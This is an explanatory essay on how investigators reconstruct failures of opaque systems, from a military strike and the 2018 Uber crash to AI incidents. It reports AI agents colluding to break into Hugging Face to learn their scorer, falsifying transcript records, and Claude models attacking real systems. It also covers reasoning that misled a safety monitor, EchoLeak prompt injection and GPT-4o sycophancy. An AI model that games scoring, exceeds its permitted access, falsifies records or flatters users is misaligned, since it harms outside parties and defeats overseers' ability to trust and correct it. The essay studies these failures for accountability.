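Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that what matters most is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". He thinks the debate over whether people or machines decide overlooks this. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. If AI copies the existing procedure, it can produce the same errors faster. A military that does not assess the effects of its operations cannot tell whether its tools reduce these errors or add to them.

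Lewis is right that the military can learn Maven's error rate only by checking strikes afterwards. The error in Minab came to light because more than 100 children died in a school and pictures spread worldwide. If the same stale database led to a strike on an empty warehouse that had once been a barracks, perhaps nobody would notice, and staff would count the strike as a success. Checking afterwards would not have saved the children in Minab, however, and it does not replace checking a target before a strike.

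By the end of the first month, the United States and Israel had struck 13,000 targets. Centcom could draw a random sample of the American ones and establish what each building was. If auditors examined 300 targets and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), which would be 130 wrong targets out of 13,000. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, they would have to examine about 3,000 targets without finding an error.

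Auditors would also need evidence that did not come from the target database, or they would repeat its mistakes. In Minab, Airwars used family trees, local news and testimony to establish who had died. This took months for one building, while Iran restricted foreign journalists and had shut down the internet. Nobody outside Iran has attempted anything similar for most of the other targets.

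## The investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the Minab strike, but OpenAI let outside researchers study a failure of its own AI within weeks and publish their findings. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks themselves instead of advising a person. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

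### Six days on OpenAI's premises

Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt describe their inquiry in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They expected it to take two days, but it took six, over three visits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the data came from 7 July or later.

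The investigators worked mainly from transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. They also had a log of the agents' main message board, whose 1.2 million entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

| Visit | Transcripts | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | More about the agents' reasoning, but from only about 30% of their activity |
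| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A nearly complete history, including the discovery that agents had falsified some records |

OpenAI had picked the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, so that sample may have overrepresented the most active attackers. For the third visit, it searched for every agent that had used the message board. To test how complete this set was, the investigators took 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They matched 93 to the exact action and six more to a likely author. They concluded that their set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, although one miss in a sample of 100 is still consistent with a gap of about 5%.

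OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI added the last question. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but not retrieve it themselves.

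About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so the investigators could not question it or rerun the system on the recorded inputs.

OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning in the public version, compared with more than 100 in the private one, and the investigators paraphrased others. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

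### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. At first the agents had seemed to break in to steal the test's answers, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported.

This conclusion rests partly on the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack around its busiest hour. An AI model read them and marked every motive it found in the agents' reasoning. It marked an interest in the scoring for 97 agents and an interest in solutions or other agents' past attempts for 89, so these counts barely separate the two motives. The model also chose a main motive for each agent, which was the scoring for about 60% and solutions or past attempts for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully,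 and they suspect that many agents wanted past attempts for some purpose other than copying a solution.

The agents' situation is better evidence. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, they had worked out the answers without breaking into Hugging Face. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in an unintended way. Details of the scorer might have solved that problem, but more answers would not have. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have earned full marks with the answers they already had.

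The investigators found strong signs that agents knew the attack was outside their task, but they examined only 10 to 30 transcripts for this. They searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person and found between three and six, but none of them did so. One agent refused to join the attack because it judged the activity malicious.

### Records that the agents had falsified

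At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries, in which the recorded command or its result differed from what happened. When the agents' reasoning gave a purpose, it was to fool the automated scorer, not people. The false entries the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST".

There were probably more cases than the investigators found. An earlier search for deception had missed the false entries altogether, and the later one missed a case that the investigators knew about from other evidence. A skilful falsification would also be harder to find than a clumsy test. Wijk and colleagues doubt that agents managed one, because they would have expected to see moderately skilful attempts as well. Their argument is reasonable, but it depends on the same kind of search that had already missed the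 false entries.

The message log has a similar weakness. Agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it by 19 July, and OpenAI did not copy it until 20 July, so agents could have deleted or changed messages before then. The investigators think this is unlikely because every attempt to delete messages that they saw failed. However, they had no transcripts from those last days.

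The tapes from the Vincennes recorded radar data independently of the crew, but OpenAI's agents could alter part of the evidence about themselves. Hugging Face's analysis was more independent. It counted about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, but it could show only what the agents did on the company's systems, not why they did it.

System resets had also erased the record of about 3 to 4% of the agents' activity, and the transcripts gave no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent saw the time. When they tested this method on known times that they had hidden, the median error was 12 seconds and the worst was about nine hours.

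### Can written reasoning show a motive?

Even an accurate transcript may not reveal why an agent acted, because a model's chain of thought can omit or misstate what drove the action. The reason can't be inferred from the action alone either. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a model may do something harmful for benign reasons, and calls for follow-up experiments to determine why it acted, which it calls "model forensics".

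Wijk and colleagues could not run such experiments on OpenAI's research model, but Anthropic could run them on its own models after four incidents in which versions of Claude broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treated three of the incidents more as operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that the internet was part of a simulation. In September, the company withdrew this explanation and admitted that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed.

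The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic reran the model from points in its transcript with the evidence changed. From one of these points, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it continued to act outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns with either set of evidence, so its stated doubts seem to have had little effect on what it did.

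The belief in a simulation still mattered, however. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the target was a live machine on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Asking the model about its actions was less informative. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the question was described as a private note that its operators would not read.

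OpenAI's agents may well have attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scoring, since that motive fits both their reasoning and their situation. But the transcripts cannot show whether the agents would have left Hugging Face alone if they had known how the scoring worked. Someone would have to give the research model that information and run it again to find out.

### Trusting one model's account of another

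Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). One person would need more than 30 working years to read 1,300 transcripts of one million tokens each, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, search and summarise the transcripts. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model.

GPT-5.6 Sol made serious mistakes. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart and reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. One agent had submitted a malicious change to private Hugging Face software under a harmless description, but GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

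Anthropic measured a similar effect in a monitor that used a Claude model to look for dangerous actions. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it had access to Mythos 5's reasoning, and about 50% when it didn't, apparently because the reasoning contained claims that nothing was real. In another of the incidents, though, the monitor caught the attack only because the attacking model had written about the harm it was causing. Investigators may therefore do best to have transcripts analysed both with and without the reasoning, and to read the passages where the results differ themselves.

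GPT-5.6 Sol might also have deliberately misled the investigators, since copies of it had helped other agents do things they knew to be unwanted. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies but are not confident they would have detected any. Their position was much like that of a commander looking at a building marked on a screen, and they write that they had to defer to the model "to a substantial extent in practice".

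The investigators' reliance on the model was not necessarily automation bias, because they knew it was unreliable and could not have covered the material in six days without it. Omission errors were probably the bigger risk. The model had usually picked out the transcript passages they read, so they could easily have missed something important that it passed over.

The investigators checked some results against other evidence. For example, OpenAI supplied the exact times of 20 actions, and these matched the investigators' estimates to within a few minutes. They had no comparable check on the motives. If they had read even 20 of the 100 transcripts around the point where the agent joined the attack, they could have roughly estimated how often the model's labels were wrong.

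### What the inquiry left out

One critic praised the investigators but accused OpenAI of demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The critic wanted a neutral party to have the kind of access American air-accident investigators have and to control its own report.

The investigation's terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident, and how the behaviour arose in training. The report therefore does not explain why OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. It also covers events only up to 13 July, although agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after that.

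OpenAI published its own report on the same day. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026) that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed known facts and contained little about the company's decisions or safety culture. If he is right, neither report covers the human side of the failure, which was central to the inquiries into the Patriot shootdowns.

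OpenAI widened the investigators' access when they showed they needed more. In early August the investigators proposed a fuller set of transcripts, but OpenAI went ahead with the existing ones, saying the full set would take much longer to assemble. After the investigators warned in their second draft that they had seen only a minority of the activity, OpenAI confirmed this with its own analysis, collected about 1,200 transcripts and invited them back. If the inquiry had ended after the second visit, the investigators would have missed the falsified records. Wijk and colleagues call the exercise "an excellent precedent".

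The investigators also disclose a conflict of interest. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and they worried that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators. They say these concerns influenced some of their judgement calls about drafting and redactions, but that they stand by their conclusions. They do not list those judgement calls, so readers cannot assess the effect.

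Broad access also doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The Hugging Face findings did become public, and METR's president testified about the incident to a Senate subcommittee five weeks later (Painter, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

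### Looking for causes in training

METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

Under the proposal, investigators would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the company's planned remedies would address the cause. They could run every model involved, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but says a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

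Anthropic's assessment came closer to this in access, but it had no independence.

| | METR and Redwood inquiry | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | Outsiders | The company's own staff |
| Transcripts | About 1,300, supplied by OpenAI | About 481 million, searched by software |
| Could they rerun the main models? | No | Yes |
| Did they examine training? | No | Yes |
| Who controlled publication? | OpenAI could redact | Anthropic |

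Even with this access, Anthropic found no single root cause. It did find mild forms of the same biased reasoning in roughly 2 to 3% of Mythos 5's training episodes, where the model recognised a rule and then justified bypassing it. The rate did not rise during training, which suggests that training was not directly rewarding this reasoning.

A better clue came from another experiment, in which Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack with a task that no agent could complete honestly. None of the eight production models tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that encourage cheating did so in 38% of runs.

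OpenAI asked whether its test contributed, and Wijk and colleagues answered that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible. Anthropic's result suggests that an impossible task is not enough, and that a model may also need to have learned to cheat. Anthropic used a simulation with different models, so its result doesn't show what happened at OpenAI. To test this explanation there, investigators would need to know whether OpenAI had rewarded its research model for cheating during training. That was outside the scope of the inquiry, and OpenAI redacted some details of the model's training.

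Anthropic's experience also suggests that outsiders can help before they have examined anything. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a group of tests with internet access. It found those tests, and the fourth incident, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic has also published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so other researchers can check its reading of that case.

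## How investigators find out why an opaque system failed

Anthropic could rerun its model with the evidence changed, while the outside investigators at OpenAI could only read what the agents had left behind. Records show what happened, but to learn why a system failed, an investigator usually has to make it fail again. The work follows much the same order for a missile-warning computer as for a language model:

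1. Fix the evidence: copy the logs, the inputs and the software before anyone changes or deletes them.
2. Reconstruct the output: establish what the system received, what it produced and when.
3. Reproduce the failure: run the same version again on the recorded inputs.
4. Vary one factor at a time: change one input, setting or component and see whether the failure goes away.
5. Form a causal account: work out which factors together produced the failure, including what people did.
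6. Test the repair: run the corrected system on the original case, and on other cases in case the correction causes new failures.

NORAD's engineers followed most of these steps in 1980, when they traced false missile counts to a chip. The investigation of a 2018 car crash in Arizona shows how much the same steps can reveal when part of the system has learned from data.

### Six seconds in Tempe

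On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test automated driving killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Uber's software drove the car itself, so it was not a decision-support system. An operator in the driver's seat had to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, obtained the car's data from Uber. Uber also played back the sensor readings at the board's request, and investigators built a timeline from them. Most of the classifications came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

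| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown | Switching between still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
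| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

The software tracked the woman for 5.6 seconds but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, which it usually predicted would stay where it was. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software predicted that the "vehicle" or "bicycle" would travel along its lane. Neither prediction had her walking into the car's path.

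The software first predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding it would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed, so the software did nothing for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. The operator got no alert when the delay began. At 0.2 seconds before impact, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

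The car began to slow about 1.5 seconds before impact because the software was preparing for a right turn at the next junction. Investigators could tell this from the log, which contained the plan for that turn, made 3.6 seconds before impact. From the speeds alone, they would have mistaken the slowing for a reaction to the woman.

### What the driving log left out

The log helped investigators explain the wrong predictions more than the wrong classifications. Uber's engineers had written the rule that discarded an object's history, so they could identify it. It is harder to say why the software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. NTSB writes that she was crossing away from a crosswalk and that the design did not account for jaywalkers. This explains the predicted path but is a weaker explanation of the label, because the same report describes how the software handled people it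 had classified as pedestrians away from crosswalks. Investigators could have tested the explanation by running the classifier again without the bicycle, or with the woman at a crosswalk.

The driving log also could not show why the operator failed to intervene. As in the Vincennes investigation, other recorded data corrected a witness's account. The operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed the system's status, but the tablet had recorded no alerts or entries just before the crash. Video from inside the car showed her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Her phone records showed that she was streaming a television show.

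Recordings can also be misleading. In the forward-facing video, the woman appears only about two seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the road at the same hour found that visibility was much better than it appeared in the video. They concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Uber's decisions also contributed. The company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and it rarely reviewed video of its operators, though it could have. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because its radar and Volvo's used the same frequencies. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing causes. It expected an experimental system to make mistakes and concluded that Uber should have guarded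 against them.

### Testing the repair

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay and let the brakes act faster. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through the new version. According to Uber, the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it.

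Uber's test suggests that the repair would have prevented the crash, but it doesn't show which part of the repair mattered, because the new version contained all of these changes and others. A rough calculation from the logged speeds helps to separate their effects. If Uber had removed only the delay, and the brakes had begun to act 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would still have hit the woman at about 35 mph, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. With the later, looser limit as well, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph. Most of the benefit therefore came from recognising her earlier.

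Volvo simulated what its own emergency braking would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's walk. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors. Thatcham Research, a British testing centre, avoided that assumption by sending a real Volvo towards a motorised dummy with a bicycle on a closed track. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially.

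A repair can also bring back the problem the old design was meant to solve. Uber said that removing the delay had not increased braking for false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash.

### Which records answer which question

A failure by an AI agent can have more sources than a failure by Uber's car, because the agent also reads instructions, web pages and the output of other programs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes into three groups and lists the records investigators need for each.

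| Group | Possible causes | Records that help |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data, feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, the code around the model | Technical documentation, logs of changes between versions, the standing instructions, logs from the surrounding code |
| Contextual factors | An unclear task, a broken tool, false or malicious text that the agent read | The user's request, the outside text, each tool's version, permissions, state and errors |
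| Cognitive errors | The agent missed an input, misunderstood it, chose badly or carried out its choice badly | The agent's written reasoning, its answers and actions, and the time of each |

Written reasoning and records of actions can help with all three groups. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe visible mistakes in an agent's actions, and they stress that the word doesn't imply a human-like mind.

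One scheme for analyzing failures separates contextual factors, system factors and cognitive errors. It has been applied to EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The email was a contextual factor, and the failure to filter it was a system factor. The cognitive error is unknown. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's own, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Each possibility calls for a different repair. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, but to judge whether the fix is adequate, outsiders would need documentation of it as well as Copilot's logs and reasoning.

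The three groups cover the agent better than the people around it. In Tempe, the discarded tracking history would be a system factor, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk a contextual factor, and the wrong classification an error of understanding. The distracted operator doesn't clearly fit any group, although the NTSB considered her inattention the probable cause. For a decision-support system, investigators would also need records of what the user saw and opened.

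### How access limits the conclusion

Few investigators can get all of these records. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) argue that the conclusions an investigator can draw depend first on their level of access. They distinguish full access to the model and its training data (white-box), partial access to the logs and other records of its use (grey-box), and access to inputs and outputs only (black-box).

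In one hypothetical case, a financial advice firm uses an assistant built on another company's model. Over several weeks the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, then makes an unauthorised transaction. Someone may have planted bad examples in the training data, corrupted an entry in the firm's document database or hidden instructions in a text. The cause could also be a model update or weak checks on transactions.

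| Investigator | Access | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's provider | Full | Planted training examples led to the steering | High |
| The advice firm | Partial | The database entry alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and the transaction checks ran as configured | Medium |
| The regulator | Outside | The harmful behaviour is systematic, but its cause could lie in the model or in its inputs | Low |

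The firm cannot find the planted examples, but it can rule out two other explanations. The regulator has to experiment on a model that imitates the original, and it later learns that the provider has already updated the original.

Evidence also disappears at different speeds. The model's exact input is usually lost at once unless someone logged it, and a document database changes whenever staff add or remove a file. Training data lasts longest and often explains the most, but the developer usually keeps it. The people who first notice the harm are therefore often the least able to get the evidence that would explain it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to start with the evidence that will disappear first, even if longer-lasting evidence would be more useful.

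The provider's high confidence is part of an invented story, and a real provider might be less sure. Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves warn that methods for linking behaviour to particular training examples are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce, so full access makes a firm conclusion possible but does not guarantee one.

### Why a failure may not come back

A language model gives a probability for each possible next word fragment, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore produce a right answer one time and a wrong answer another. The temperature setting controls how often the software picks less likely fragments, and the seed is the number that starts the sequence of random choices. Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include both, along with the exact version of the model.

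Providers can also change a model without telling users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI did not announce the update beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. Someone who received dangerous advice on Saturday and repeated the question on Wednesday would have been testing a different model under the same name.

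Databases cause a similar problem, because many systems look up documents or records before they answer. After a strike on a wrong target, staff might rightly correct the faulty entry in the target database. If investigators then reran the software, it would retrieve the corrected entry and make the right recommendation. To reproduce the error, they would need a copy of the database as it stood on the day of the strike. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for a verifiable, timestamped record that ties each output to the model version, settings and database contents behind it, and they list this as an unsolved problem.

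Investigators may have to run even a perfect copy of the system many times to reproduce a failure. If the failure occurs in 1% of runs, the chance of not seeing it in n independent runs is 0.99ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is 63% after 100 runs and reaches 95% after 299.

An investigator who reruns a case ten times without a failure has learned little, because the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Comparing two conditions takes many more runs. An investigator would need about 4,700 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a repair has halved a failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. That many runs is practical for a short question to a chatbot, but may be impossible for an agent that works for days on each task.

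### Four ways of asking why

Investigators cannot vary every word of an input and every part of a model, so they need to narrow the search. Several tools can help by generating explanations of an output. An explanation is faithful if it identifies what affected the output, but the experiments with doctors showed that an unfaithful one can still be convincing.

**Feature attribution** gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. The heatmaps that doctors saw on X-rays are one example. To test an attribution, researchers can remove the features with the highest scores and see how far the prediction drops, or keep only those features and see how much of the prediction remains. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that these tests measure different things, so calling a method "faithful" means little unless readers know which test it passed.

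How well attribution works depends on the data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested two widely used methods, SHAP and LIME, on models that predict house prices and wine quality. The explanations failed a faithfulness test in about 6% of cases for houses and 20 to 26% for wine. SHAP's ranking of the features agreed fairly well with their real effects for houses (an average of 0.62, where random rankings would score 0) but much less for wine (0.20 to 0.35). The wine data's eleven chemical measurements tend to rise and fall together, which makes it hard to tell which of them the model is using. The changes of phone and address that could raise a Lavender score may also happen together, so an attribution method might credit the wrong one.

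**Changed-input tests** are more direct. If software marks a building as a command post and an investigator suspects the trucks outside are the reason, the investigator can remove them from the picture and run the software again. If the marking disappears, the trucks mattered in this case. The main danger is an unrealistic edit, because bad retouching may itself change the output.

Asking a language model what would have changed its answer is not a reliable way to find out why it failed. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested this with several models in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. When asked to change an input so that it would lead to a different answer, the models usually succeeded, but they changed far more than necessary, which made it hard to tell what the original answer depended on. When asked for the smallest change that would work, they usually changed too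 little, and the answer stayed the same.

Anyone with access to the model can at least check such explanations. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes feeding the edited sentence back into the model to see whether its answer changes. If a model instead lists the words that mattered, researchers delete those words and run it again. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) applies the first check to ten models, and separately measures how small the edits are and whether they affect the words that people consider important. Measuring these separately is useful because a model may depend on words that no person would have picked.

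**Chain of thought** is the easiest explanation to read. Researchers often test it with a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes one such test. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then gets it again with a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours a different answer. If the model switches to the professor's answer, the hint very probably influenced it, and researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

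A model's explanation often does not mention a hint that influenced its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Anthropic in which two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, were faithful in as few as 25% of cases for some kinds of hint. The results also depend heavily on where researchers look, because many models write private reasoning before the answer that users see. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its private reasoning but in none of its answers. Two other models acknowledged them in 97.8% of their reasoning but in only 3.0% and 5.3% of their answers. These were extreme cases, but they show why an investigator who has only the answers may miss a cause that the model wrote down in its reasoning.

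The size of the problem is uncertain, partly because scoring methods disagree. *Lie to Me* used two automatic methods to judge the same kind of output, and one rated 69.7% of it faithful while the other rated 82.6% faithful. They differed most over hints that encouraged the model to agree with the user. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* also disputes the test itself, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model may mention a hint that didn't influence it. The objection is fair because any summary of reasons leaves something out, but omitting the cause of a failure is more serious than omitting a detail.

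Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite research by Baker and colleagues (2025) showing that penalising a model for writing about cheating could lead it to hide the cheating. A developer who trains a model to produce harmless-looking reasoning may therefore destroy evidence that investigators later need.

**Tracing internal computation** means looking for the cause inside the model. Researchers identify features, which are patterns of activity that seem to correspond to a concept such as anger or a place name, then try to establish which of them led to the output. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested one method, SHAP, by using it to score the influence of 116 features. The researchers then strengthened or weakened those features to see their actual effects.

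The scores correlated weakly with how much each feature mattered (0.26 and 0.28 for two types of classifier), accounting for less than a tenth of the variation. They showed no reliable relation to whether a feature made the output more or less likely. An investigator who relied on them could identify a feature involved in a failure without knowing whether it had caused the failure or worked against it. The simpler classifier's own weights predicted the direction of the effect better, with a correlation of 0.41. These results concern one method, and other kinds of tracing may not be as weak.

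The researchers could measure SHAP's errors only because they could also change the features directly. The same is true of the other tools. An attribution score or a written reason works best as a suggestion about what to change in the next run. The result of that run is stronger evidence than the explanation.

### A developer unsure of its own model

OpenAI had everything that the white-box investigator in the financial example had, yet it could not say exactly why GPT-4o had become sycophantic. The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of users' feedback and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. One change was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually but "may have played a part" in the sycophancy when combined. It believed that the changes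 together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It had seen memory make the problem worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

If OpenAI was right that the harm came from the combination of changes, varying them one at a time would have made each one look harmless. To separate the effects of three changes completely, the company would have had to train eight versions of the model, one for each combination, and measure the flattery in each. Ten changes would require 1,024 versions. Investigators of a car's braking rules can run such combinations in simulation, but each new version of a language model requires more training.

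OpenAI published this account only a week after completing the rollout, so some of the uncertainty may reflect a lack of time. It also had no pre-release test that specifically tracked sycophancy. Results from its standard evaluations and a small user trial looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

OpenAI did better with a less serious problem. Its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins far too often, and such mentions are also much easier to count than flattery. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the problem to a training reward that favoured such creatures. The clue was that the mentions were concentrated in one personality setting, "Nerdy". According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times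 as many mentions per response as all other settings combined.

The problem continued after OpenAI found the cause. The company withdrew the Nerdy setting, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but its next model, GPT-5.5, had already started training. That model mentioned the creatures more often than its predecessor, even though OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction to its programming tool not to talk about goblins unless they were relevant. A habit that a model has learned can spread beyond the setting in which training rewarded it, which makes it harder to remove than a faulty chip like NORAD's.

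### Explanations for engineers or for soldiers?

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations are valuable mainly to the engineers who design a system or investigate its failures, and much less to the soldiers who use it. An unsupervised weapon has nobody to read its explanations during an attack. If someone does supervise it, a short explanation may omit the factor that matters, and a full one may take too long to read in combat. In an example Wood takes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, an image classifier produced almost identical heatmaps as evidence that a picture showed a husky and that the same picture showed a flute. He also fears that armies will treat explainability as a formality and neglect training.

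Wood would rather soldiers know a system the way a handler knows a dog. The handler can't tell what the dog is thinking but has learned when it will behave and when it may not. An animal psychologist might be much better at explaining dogs in general but worse at predicting what this one will do.

The research on faithfulness supports the first part of the argument. An engineer who doubts an explanation can change the input and run the system again, while a commander with two minutes to decide must accept or reject the explanation without testing it. The experiments with doctors also suggest that explanations make people more likely to accept a system's recommendations, but help them less in finding its errors.

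The comparison with dogs is less convincing for software that recommends targets. A handler soon sees whether the dog has behaved, but an officer may never learn whether a building was a command post. An officer who has approved 500 recommendations without hearing how any of them turned out is familiar with the software but cannot have calibrated trust in it. Software can also change overnight, as GPT-4o did, and the officer may not notice, whereas a handler would notice if the dog were replaced. Wood's approach would therefore require telling officers regularly how past recommendations turned out and warning them whenever the software changes.

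Wood also cites the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 as a failure of human-machine cooperation that explainable software would not have prevented. He is probably right, since the Vincennes' crew already had the correct altitude on their displays. But he quotes a description that attributes the failure to "overconfidence in the abilities of the system". That fits the official inquiry badly, because the crew had trusted one another over the system's data.

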